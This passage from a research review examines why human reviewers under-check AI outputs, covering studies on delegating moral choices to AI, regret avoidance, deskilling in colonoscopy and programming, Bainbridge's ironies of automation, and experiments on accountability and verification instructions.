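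Participants who involved ChatGPT gave the stranger significantly less. Tontrup and Sprigman found that generous people, who would normally give more and feel worse about keeping the money, were more likely to involve ChatGPT, so the difference doesn't seem to come from selfish people choosing it more often. People who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it, though they may have formed that view to justify what they did.

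A control group could use an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps. This was meant to separate the effect of a machine that seems able to bear responsibility from the effect of putting any technology between giver and recipient. Ciardo's robot and the pump differ in the same way. The distinction matters for oversight because current AI models talk, give reasons and seem to hold opinions, so a reviewer may find it easier to share responsibility with one than with a spreadsheet that gives the same answer.

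The participants who rolled dice or divided money profited directly from behaving badly, while most reviewers gain only a little time by approving a bad output. The closest parallel is a reviewer who benefits from approval, such as a loan officer paid by commission who suspects that an applicant cannot repay. If an AI recommends the loan, the officer can approve it without having to think of that as a choice to harm the applicant.

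## Relief from hard choices

Some choices are unpleasant even when they take little work and nobody will blame the chooser. A benefits officer who can help only one of two deserving families may dread the decision, feel torn while making it and regret it afterwards. The officer may hope to avoid these feelings by handing the choice to a colleague or a machine. In the inequality, k is the reviewer's discomfort at owning the decision. It is separate from the effort c because a decision can take seconds and still be painful.

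In the 1970s, the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann used the term "defensive avoidance" for putting off a stressful decision, ignoring it or passing it to someone else. Later researchers tried to identify the feeling people were avoiding. People feel disappointment when things turn out worse than they hoped, whoever made the choice. They feel regret when they also think their own choice was at fault, so letting someone else choose should reduce only regret.

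### Passing the choice to another person

In *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams ran eight experiments on choices people made for themselves, where no boss could blame them. Participants could choose or let another person choose for them. The table shows how many delegated in five of the experiments, one of which had two versions.

| Choice | Easy version | Difficult version |
|---|---|---|
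| Earphones to keep | 11% | 28% |
| Flavour of jelly bean to taste | 17% | 28% |
| Whether to have neck surgery (imagined) | 20% | 38% |
| A new doctor (imagined) | 29% | 44% |
| A film, with a friend who has seen both (imagined) | 57% | 79% |
| A film, with a friend who has seen neither (imagined) | 30% | 54% |

People delegated more in every difficult version, though the jelly bean result was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The difficult version of the surgery experiment offered the same options as the easy one but described them in medical jargon instead of plain language.

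Difficult choices also take more effort, so people may have delegated to save work. If so, they should have delegated less when the choice mattered more. In the experiment on doctors, some participants would have to keep their choice for a year or pay to switch, while others could switch freely. The share who delegated did not differ significantly between the two groups. But participants rated the binding choice only slightly more important (4.93 against 4.56 out of 7), so this was a weak test of whether people delegated to save effort.

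The film experiment shows that people will pass a hard choice to someone who knows no more than they do. They still cared about expertise, since 68% delegated to the friend who had seen the films and 42% to the one who had not. Harder choices increased delegation by about the same amount for both friends.

People also expected delegation to make them feel less responsible. In a pilot study, 196 people imagined disliking an ice cream. They rated their own responsibility at 5.91 out of 7 if they had picked the flavour and 4.52 if the seller had. Their rating of the seller's responsibility rose from 1.69 to 3.27, so they shifted responsibility to the seller.

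Another experiment tested whether regret explains the pattern by asking 823 people to imagine choosing between two ice creams. They rated how much they would prefer the seller to choose, and how much regret and disappointment they would expect to feel after choosing badly. Their preference for the seller choosing was stronger when the two flavours were close in appeal, but not when both were unappealing. If people delegated to avoid a bad result, that preference should have been stronger for unappealing flavours too. In a statistical model of the ratings, anticipated regret predicted delegation directly, while anticipated disappointment predicted it only through regret.

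Steffel and Williams conclude that people delegate to avoid regret rather than disappointment, but the evidence for that contrast is thin. On a seven-point scale, the part of the effect that ran from difficulty through regret was between 0.003 and 0.04 points, and the part through disappointment was between −0.02 and 0.04, so the ranges overlap almost completely. A much larger part, between 0.18 and 0.41 points, ran through the feeling of difficulty without either emotion. Most of the effect therefore came from something the questions about regret and disappointment did not measure, possibly the conflict of choosing or just the effort.

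In one experiment, participants could buy tea from a large selection or buy nothing. When they had to choose the tea themselves, 37% bought some, compared with 86% when a shop assistant could choose for them. Delegation appeals to people partly because it gets the decision made. Reviewers often can't leave a file undecided, so accepting the machine's recommendation may be their only way to avoid a hard choice.

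### Regret after taking advice

People may be wrong to expect less regret. Stachowicz and Idzikowska, in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, asked 212 people to imagine buying an airline ticket, a winter jacket and shares after getting advice from an AI or a human expert. Every story ended badly because the buyer had either followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice.

Average regret was about 4 out of 5 in both cases and did not differ overall between AI and human advisers. People who followed wrong advice reported regret of 4.10 if it came from an AI and 3.96 if it came from an expert, which is not a significant difference. Following a machine's advice therefore gave no visible protection from regret.

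For a reviewer, the equality of the regret matters as much as its level. If wrongly accepting an output feels as bad as wrongly overriding one, regret alone gives no reason to side with the machine. The threshold for overriding stays at a 0.5 probability that the output is wrong, as it does when both errors bring equal blame.

The study is weak evidence, though. Answers to the two questions that made up the regret score agreed poorly with each other, and Stachowicz and Idzikowska excluded 154 of the 366 participants. Every version of the stories included an adviser, so the study cannot show whether advice reduces regret compared with deciding alone. The buyers in the stories also made the final choice themselves, so the findings may not apply to people who delegate.

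### A donation that an AI could decide

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave 5,639 people a moral choice that they could hand to a machine. One option was a $5 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would buy a mosquito net for one child. The other was a $7 donation to Helen Keller International, which would buy vitamin A for seven children. The malaria donation would go ahead unless the participant switched within 20 seconds. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten, and nobody's own payment depended on the choice.

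Before choosing, each participant could delegate the decision, half of them to another participant and half to an AI. They were told nothing else about the AI, which was a neural network trained on the choices of people who had decided for themselves. Those who delegated never found out which donation was made. This was meant to keep regret or relief about the result from affecting the experiment.

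| Share who delegated | To an AI | To a person |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (800 people, mostly students) | 17.0% | 6.75% |
| Study 2 (over 4,800 people in Germany and the US) | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Study 2, hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |
| Study 2, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |

Most people kept the decision in every condition, but those who could delegate to an AI did so more often than those who could delegate to another person, even though surveys usually find that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. The gap was similar in both countries and across age groups. It also appeared in a follow-up with 592 people, some of whom learned that the other participant had already chosen and would have nothing more to do, so concern about burdening someone else does not explain it.

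People who found the choice harder delegated more often. In Study 2, 41.0% of those who rated it "very difficult" delegated, compared with 16.8% of those who rated it "very easy". This fits the emotional account. But people rated the difficulty after deciding whether to delegate, so some may have justified avoiding the choice by calling it difficult.

Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that relief alone cannot explain why participants preferred to delegate to an AI, since delegating to a person would have spared them the choice just as well. They suggest that the AI also gave participants an excuse. Someone can justify passing a moral choice to an AI by saying that it will choose better, but has no good reason to pass the choice to a random stranger.

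In Study 1, 68 of the 400 people who could delegate to an AI did so. About 30 of them wrote that it would make a better decision, and about 13 mentioned handing over responsibility. Of the 400 who could delegate to a person, 27 did. Only one of them expected a better decision, and about 12 mentioned responsibility. The number who said they wanted to shed responsibility was thus almost the same for both delegates, and most of the AI's extra appeal came from people who said it would choose better. They may have meant it, or they may have thought it a more respectable reason than avoiding responsibility.

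To separate these explanations, Hüholt and Szech varied whether the donation was real. A real decision should weigh more heavily on people and increase their wish to hand it over. Delegation to the AI rose by about 4 percentage points (p = 0.036), but delegation to a person fell by about 5. Overall delegation did not change, although the researchers had predicted a rise. They suggest that people feel a duty to decide themselves when the choice would otherwise go to another human.

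A simpler explanation is that people have more reason to care who chooses well when the donation is real, which would make them less willing to delegate to a random stranger and more willing to delegate to an AI they think is capable. The hypothetical version was also easier because people who kept the decision never had to make it. An unpleasant framing did not significantly increase delegation either. In Study 1, 12.6% of participants who had to choose which of two donation vouchers to destroy delegated the decision, compared with 11.2% of those asked to choose which charity would receive money.

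The ratings of AI are better evidence that people were making excuses. Participants rated how well an AI could make moral decisions, from 1 to 5. Among those who could delegate to an AI, the average rating was 2.63 when the donation was hypothetical and 2.81 when it was real. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. Participants were randomly assigned to these conditions, so earlier opinions about AI cannot explain the difference. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people rated the AI more highly because they wanted to use it.

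The effect is small, at 0.18 points, and it is not clear whose opinion changed. People who delegated to the AI rated it about 1.1 points higher than people who kept the decision. Making the donation real added about 4 delegators per 100 people, which would raise the average rating by only about 0.04 points. The rest of the increase must come from higher ratings among those who delegated, those who kept the decision, or both. If people who kept the decision rated the AI higher, they had no delegation to excuse, though they may have been tempted to delegate.

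If wanting relief raises people's opinion of a machine, k and p are not independent. A reviewer who dreads a decision would then find checking more burdensome and also think the AI less likely to be wrong. Asking reviewers why they accepted an output would not reveal this, because they would sincerely answer that they trusted the system.

### Layoffs

*Only a Coward hides behind AI?* (Freisinger and Schneider, 2021) studied layoff decisions through two experiments and a set of interviews. Hüholt and Szech, who describe a later version of the work, report that the main motive for delegating to AI in the interviews was to ease the burden of responsibility. This is direct testimony about relief, but the interviewees were discussing a fictional case and may act on different motives in a real one.

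In the experiments, people deciding for themselves were more willing to delegate the layoffs to an AI than people deciding for someone else. *Are we delegating responsibility to AI?* (2026), from Schneider's university, FHV, attributes this to the second group's sense of responsibility toward third parties. The hotel-booking experiments described earlier found the opposite, since people there were more eager to pass on a choice they were making for their boss. The results may differ because the office manager in those experiments could take over official responsibility for the booking, whereas an AI cannot do so for a layoff. The layoff results suggest that reviewers, who usually act for an employer, may be more reluctant to hand a painful decision to a machine than they would be in their own affairs.

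The people affected by the layoffs did not generally prefer that a human make the decision. A manager who delegates to avoid a painful choice may therefore meet less resistance from staff than expected, and so have one less reason to stay involved.

### From relief to less checking

Unlike these delegators, reviewers may still have to make the choice themselves. They receive a file with the machine's output, and reading the file closely may turn up a reason to disagree. The officer with two deserving families would then have to make the choice that the AI seemed to have settled. A reviewer who wants to avoid that choice therefore has a reason not to read the file closely.

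There is little evidence for this last step. Steffel and Williams measured anticipated regret in one of their eight experiments, and Hüholt and Szech measured felt responsibility, but neither asked people whether they felt relieved after delegating. They inferred relief from who delegated and when. Their participants also had no output to check, because they gave up control of any choice they delegated.

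In the surgery experiment, 72% of people who read the plain version answered three questions about it correctly after deciding, compared with 41% of those who read the jargon. In a pretest where the text stayed on the screen, the figures were 91% and 86%, so most people could understand the jargon. Steffel and Williams suspect that participants paid less attention to the difficult version when they could leave the decision to the doctor. But jargon is also harder to remember, and every participant had the option to delegate, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

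Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, come closer to measuring scrutiny. They asked 810 volunteers to sort ten statements about food into facts and myths. For each statement, participants could answer alone, look at ChatGPT's verdict, or read its explanation as well. The verdicts were wrong on four of the ten. A questionnaire based on Janis and Mann's work also scored participants' tendency to leave decisions to others ("buckpassing") from 0 to 12.

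People with high buckpassing scores looked at the verdict for 33% of the statements, compared with 25% for people with low scores. Among those who opened an explanation, each extra point of buckpassing was associated with giving a final answer 0.4 seconds sooner. High scorers therefore answered about 2.4 seconds sooner than low scorers, and the average time was 14 seconds. People who scored high on vigilance, the habit of gathering information carefully before deciding, took longer.

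These differences are small, and the difference in how often people looked at the verdict was no longer significant after Mei and colleagues accounted for age, education and similar factors (p = 0.06). High scorers, who read less, judged 68% of the statements correctly, compared with 71% for low scorers, and performance did not differ significantly between decision styles.

It is also uncertain whether buckpassers wanted relief. Mei and colleagues suggest that buckpassers find decisions more stressful and that the AI's answer may ease that stress, but they did not measure stress or relief during the task. One questionnaire item reads "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." A person could agree because they are modest about what they know, and consult ChatGPT for the same reason.

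No one in these experiments brought a dilemma of their own to a chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job still has to resign or stay after reading the reply. The reply can bring relief only if they then treat the question as settled. Delegation was final in the donation experiments, so they cannot show how often people do that.

If relief reduces checking, it will do so most in hard cases. Suppose that in an easy case the AI is wrong 5% of the time and owning the decision causes no discomfort. The skilled reviewer who bears the whole loss gains 30 from a check that costs 20, so they check. In a hard case, suppose the AI is wrong 8% of the time and the discomfort is 30. The gain rises to 0.08 × 0.6 × 1 × 1,000 = 48, but the cost rises to 20 + 30 = 50, so the reviewer skips the check. If one file in ten is hard, this reviewer checks 90% of the files and skips the 10% where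 the AI is wrong most often.

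## Losing the skill needed to check

The motives described so far apply to reviewers who would have a fair chance of finding an error if they looked closely. Reviewers without the skill to find errors gain little from looking, however much blame or guilt an error would bring. They may sensibly approve whatever they are given, and even those who check everything out of duty will miss most errors. If automation steadily destroys this skill, oversight could be weak even when reviewers have no wish to escape responsibility.

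### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) made the classic version of this argument, mainly about the operators of industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill and knowledge, which fade without use. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they lose this practice once a computer runs the plant. Yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

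Operators who only watch also lack a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking control. An operator responding to a sudden failure has no time for this. A reviewer who receives a finished draft is in a similar position because they have not followed the work behind it. This can happen on the first day, before any skill has faded.

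Monitoring does not replace the lost practice. Even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for rare events beyond about half an hour. Making them keep a log may not help, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

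The argument covers three problems with different remedies. Former manual operators lose a skill they once had, and practice could restore it. Strictly, *deskilling* means only this kind of loss, and *AI as Teammate* (2026) uses the word that way for medical training. New operators may never acquire the skill, so they need to learn it before they can supervise. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, even a fully skilled operator may be unable to judge those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and more practice would not solve it.

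Doing a task and catching a machine's errors in it are also different skills. A junior lawyer who cannot write a good brief can still look up the citations in one, so lost skill is an unlikely explanation for the errors at Sullivan & Cromwell. A programmer who can write a billing program might not think of the test that exposes a fault in someone else's. Evidence that people do a task worse without AI is therefore only indirect evidence that they oversee AI worse.

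### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it only on some days. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

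The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and statistical adjustment may not have removed every difference. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect how much they found. Trials usually find that AI raises detection, but in this study procedures with AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the earlier rate without it. A change in the patients could explain both this low rate and the drop.

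The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Most of the drop also came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have been about 26%. Some of their decline may be regression to the mean, since an unusually high rate in one period tends to be followed by a lower one.

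Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still practising, since they did nearly half of their procedures without AI. When dismissing other changes over time as explanations, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. They guess that relying on AI makes clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They measured none of these, but if they are right, the study is evidence of less effort and a weaker sense of responsibility at least as much as of lost skill.

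A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
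|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so a sizeable loss remains possible. AI had not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

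Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that the effect may disappear once AI is withdrawn. A temporary effect would fit a change in attention better than a lost skill, though the Norwegian doctors could also have regained some skill by practising in the final phase.

Both studies measured how well doctors did the task, but neither tested whether they caught the AI's errors. The two skills are close in colonoscopy, because a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided would probably also miss more of those that the AI fails to mark.

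Pilots provide evidence from much longer use of automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 experienced airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots' instrument scanning and manual control remained strong, even among those who said they practised infrequently. Their thinking skills had suffered more. According to *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, they had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's location and next steps, and recognizing and handling instrument failures.

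Recognizing a failed instrument means catching a machine's error, so this result is directly relevant to oversight. But the decline is inferred from how pilots performed after years of automated flying. AIN (2014), an aviation news outlet, reported that pilots who relied more on computers and let their thoughts drift were more likely to have rusty cognitive skills. This may be because staying mentally engaged preserves skill, or because pilots with weaker skills rely more on the computers.

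### Never acquiring the skill

People who learn a job with AI may never develop the skill to check its work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

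The gap was largest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. Debugging is close to the work of overseeing AI-written code, and in *Looks Fine to Me*, more proficient programmers found more of the silent defects. But the breakdown by question type was exploratory, and no one had to review an AI's work in the quiz.

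Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who only had it write code averaged 39%, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions to understand it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions.

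In other trials, people used AI for a while and were then tested without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several, including those by Bastani and colleagues, Barcaui, and Contractor and Reyes. The table lists them alongside two of the three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026).

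| Trial | Participants | Later result without AI, compared with people who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | About 1,000 school students across the trial | 17% lower on a mathematics exam |
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot that gave hints | Same trial | No detectable deficit |
| Barcaui | 120 | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
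| Liu and colleagues, fractions | 585 | 71% solved, against 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | 76% solved, against 89% |

AI can therefore help or hinder learning, and the effect seems to depend largely on how much of the thinking people do themselves. In the fractions experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where later skill was more closely related to how much people kept reasoning for themselves than to how often they asked for help. People chose how to use the AI in both studies, so neither result shows that the way they used it caused the difference in skill.

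Training with AI may even help in some jobs. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who trained with AI, though the study included only six doctors. All these trials tested whether people could do the task alone, not whether they could find errors in an AI's work.

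### Judging a stronger system

The share of errors a reviewer can catch can also fall because the system improves, even if the reviewer loses no skill. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, of which a reviewer could find 60, so d is 0.6. A new version eliminates 50 of those 60 and 10 of the other 40. Of the 40 errors that remain, the reviewer can find 10, so d falls to 0.25.

In *Bias in the Loop*, people who reviewed emissions figures caught most simple slips but missed most errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. If a better AI stopped making simple slips, the same people would catch a much smaller share of its errors.

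Some work is easier to check than to do, so Bainbridge's "impossible task" is not always impossible. Someone who cannot solve an equation can still substitute the answer into it and see whether it works. But many decisions, such as whether to operate on a patient, have no such test, so a person with weaker judgment has little basis for checking them.

### Skill fades slowly, but scrutiny can fall in minutes

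People usually lose a skill over months or years, as memory weakens and old habits fade, and they can't regain it at once. Scrutiny can change faster because people choose how closely to check each output, and a new belief or incentive can immediately alter that choice. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* seemed to relax after a single correct task, while payment and feedback made Shaw and Nave's participants reject more wrong answers.

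Liu and colleagues' results need careful interpretation for the same reason. Their sessions lasted about 10 to 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget fractions. The people without AI had practised on the earlier problems, while many of those with AI had copied the answers. Some people in the AI group also stopped trying. In the reading experiment, that group skipped 8% of the later questions, compared with 1% for the other group, although wrong answers carried no penalty. The drop in performance therefore reflects missed practice and reduced effort more than the loss of an existing skill.

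### A loop between checking and skill

Over time, weak scrutiny and lost skill could reinforce each other. A reviewer who checks less gets less practice at finding errors, so later checks take more effort and find less, which makes deferring to the machine more attractive. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in this way. They warn that the damage could spread to the AI, because developers train models on human feedback. *Flight rules for clinical AI* describes a similar cycle in aviation, where the loss of human skill creates a need for even more automation.

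The inequality shows how such a loop could become hard to reverse. With an error rate of 5%, a loss of 1,000 and a checking cost of 20, a reviewer who bears the whole loss checks as long as d is above 0.4. Suppose a skilled reviewer, with d at 0.6, comes to bear only half the loss and stops checking, and d then falls by 3% a month, a rate chosen only for illustration.

If the reviewer bears the whole loss again after 6 months, d is still 0.50. A check gains 25, so the reviewer starts checking again and can rebuild the lost skill. If this change comes after 14 months, d is 0.39 and a check gains only 19.6, so the reviewer keeps approving without checking. By then, the reviewer needs retraining as well as full responsibility.

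In this example, a loss of responsibility starts the decline, but Bainbridge's argument suggests that a loss of skill could also start it. If people stay skilled by doing the task and not by checking it, d will fall even for a reviewer who checks everything, until checking no longer seems worthwhile. Liu and colleagues propose a loop that does not require lost skill. Once people are used to getting answers in seconds, working unaided feels harder, so they hand over more work and become even less used to working unaided. This raises c in the inequality and leaves d unchanged.

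No study seems to have followed the whole loop by measuring the same people's checking and skill repeatedly. Fan found no study of general-purpose assistants that linked individuals' use to their later unaided skill at a meaningful scale. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) comes closest. It questioned participants in three waves, during which the share who used AI for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. The paper presents changes in their confidence as signs that their skills were eroding, but it did not test those skills. People who discover how hard it is to verify an AI's answer may become less confident without becoming worse at verifying.

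## Tests that separate responsibility from skill

Weak scrutiny and lost skill can each lead to the other, so watching reviewers at work cannot show which came first. An experiment can separate responsibility from skill by changing one and holding the other fixed. Responsibility is easier to change, because researchers can tell people that they will have to justify their decisions, and a one-sentence instruction barely affects their skill.

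If reviewers fail to check because they feel little responsibility, making them answerable should restore scrutiny at once, without training. Experts should also become careless when they have nothing at stake. If reviewers fail because they lack skill, making them answerable should help little, since they would look harder and still miss the errors. Experts should then keep catching errors even with nothing at stake.

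Both accounts could be partly right, and in the inequality the effect of responsibility depends on skill. In the earlier example, where a check costs 20, bearing the whole loss instead of half was enough to make a skilled reviewer check. For a reviewer with half the skill, the same change raises the gain from checking from 7.5 to 15, which is still less than 20. An experiment on unskilled people could therefore find that accountability has no effect, even if it would work well on skilled people.

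### Making people answerable

The best-known positive result comes from an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). As Cummings describes it, participants in a flight simulation had to justify their strategies and results. Those answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. They also did better on the task as a whole, so they did not reduce errors by neglecting other work. The effect probably depends on what people have to justify, since someone who must justify only their speed has a reason to check less.

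The task probably required little skill. In the similar simulator experiment described earlier, people without an automated aid missed only 3% of the events that the aid failed to announce. Almost anyone who looked at the gauges could see the problem, so d was close to 1. The result is good evidence that people with intact skill can still scrutinize weakly, and that accountability can then strengthen their scrutiny. We can infer little from it about how much accountability would help someone who reads mammograms or legal briefs.

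Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with the help of an automated aid. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. The inequality predicts something like this. Because p and r multiply, a larger share of the loss adds most to the value of a check when the aid is often wrong. But each of the four groups had only about 13 people, which makes it hard to measure how the effect of one factor depends on the other.

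Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from imposing accountability on airline pilots, although pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) also report less automation bias among people who felt accountable, in two samples. The same researchers took part in both projects, so the findings are not fully independent. Both findings may also show only that careful people feel accountable.

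One possible reason for the failure is that pilots already feel answerable for their flying, so an experimenter could do little to increase that feeling. Accountability could then still matter, but low responsibility could not explain the automation errors of pilots who already felt fully responsible.

Another experiment suggests that accountability can change behaviour when nobody is watching. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), 40 people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in their scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021)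 appears to describe the same experiment, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

The study looked at sharing resources, which differs from catching a machine's errors, and its comparison group had an unusual reason to relax. The more useful finding is that people's behaviour changed without a matching change in what they reported about themselves. If that can happen, a survey of how accountable reviewers feel is a poor substitute for a record of what they check.

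### Telling people that checking is their duty

Employers often just tell reviewers that they must check, which is weaker than making them answerable. Skitka tested this instruction in a second experiment for NASA, with 144 students who worked the simulator alone or in pairs. Some students were told that they could verify the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and others that they must. A third group also heard about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

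| What participants heard | Commission errors, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could verify directives | 3.84 |
| They must verify directives | 3.31 |
| They must verify, plus an explanation of the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a significant difference, cutting commission errors by about a third compared with the "could verify" group. The order to verify had no detectable effect by itself, and neither did the on-screen prompt. Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6.

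The explanation gave participants knowledge without making anyone more answerable. It may have made them more suspicious of the aid, more aware of their own tendency to follow it, or slightly more skilled by teaching them what to look for. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Surprisingly, working in pairs made no significant difference either. If both people had watched as closely as a person working alone, and had missed events independently of each other, pairs would have missed on average only about 0.6 of the six unannounced events. Sharing the job may have led each of them to watch less. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so they may have been too busy to watch closely.

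In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) directly compared an appeal to responsibility with a warning about errors. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters and choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, and the researchers had planted three mistakes in each set. Two applicants were rated high despite lacking an essential requirement, and another was rated low because the system did not recognize an academic title. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening pages behind the main ranking, and software recorded every click.

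Everyone received a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check. Another read that data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. The table shows the average number of pages of detailed information on applicants that each group opened.

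| Instructions | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| Basic description | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Basic description and responsibility | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Basic description and warning about errors | 15.2 | 14.8 |

The warned group opened significantly more of these pages than the basic group for the first job, and looked at significantly more of the applicants' chatbot interviews for the second. The responsibility group did not differ significantly from the basic group on any measure of checking. But its members agreed more strongly that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible under data protection law. Only this group had read about that law, so the question may have measured whether people remembered their instructions.

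This is weaker evidence against responsibility than it looks. For the first job, the 95% confidence interval for the responsibility message's effect runs from 3.9 fewer detailed pages to 8.2 more, which includes effects larger than the warning's. A rough calculation from the averages gives p ≈ 0.08 for the difference between the warned and responsibility groups. Neither message led to better choices, but participants had little room to improve, since every group chose more than four of the five best applicants on average.

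The benefit of the warning is also uncertain. Warned participants opened more pages but spent no more time on them in total. Average times on everything behind the main ranking add up to 231 seconds for the warned group and 310 for the basic group on the first job, and 337 and 344 on the second. The warning seems to have made people check more pages while spending less time on each.

Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for why the responsibility message failed. The first draws on earlier research, which found that people perform better when they answer for how they decide than when they answer for the outcome. This may not apply here, since these participants expected questions about their reasoning. The second is that people in laboratories already expect to be evaluated, so an extra sentence about responsibility adds little. This problem affects every experiment on accountability,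 so a failed manipulation is poor evidence about an office where reviewers expect nobody to check their work.

### Restoring scrutiny does not reveal why it was lost

If accountability makes people check more, this does not show that they had stopped checking to avoid responsibility. A reviewer who expects to bear more of the loss has more reason to check, whether they had been held back by effort, discomfort or too much faith in the machine. Shaw and Nave used payment and feedback to get people solving logic puzzles to reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers, but few would conclude that those people had been trying to escape responsibility.

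The experiments do support the narrower claim that some people who have the skill to notice an error don't look for it, and that being answerable can make them look. Lost skill therefore can't be the only cause of weak scrutiny. To show that the wish to avoid responsibility is a cause, an experiment would have to give people a way to avoid responsibility and find that they checked less, while their beliefs about the machine stayed the same.

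### Experts and novices

If skill matters, experts should catch more of a machine's errors than novices when both have equally little at stake. A study by Dratsch and colleagues comes close to testing this. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

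| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

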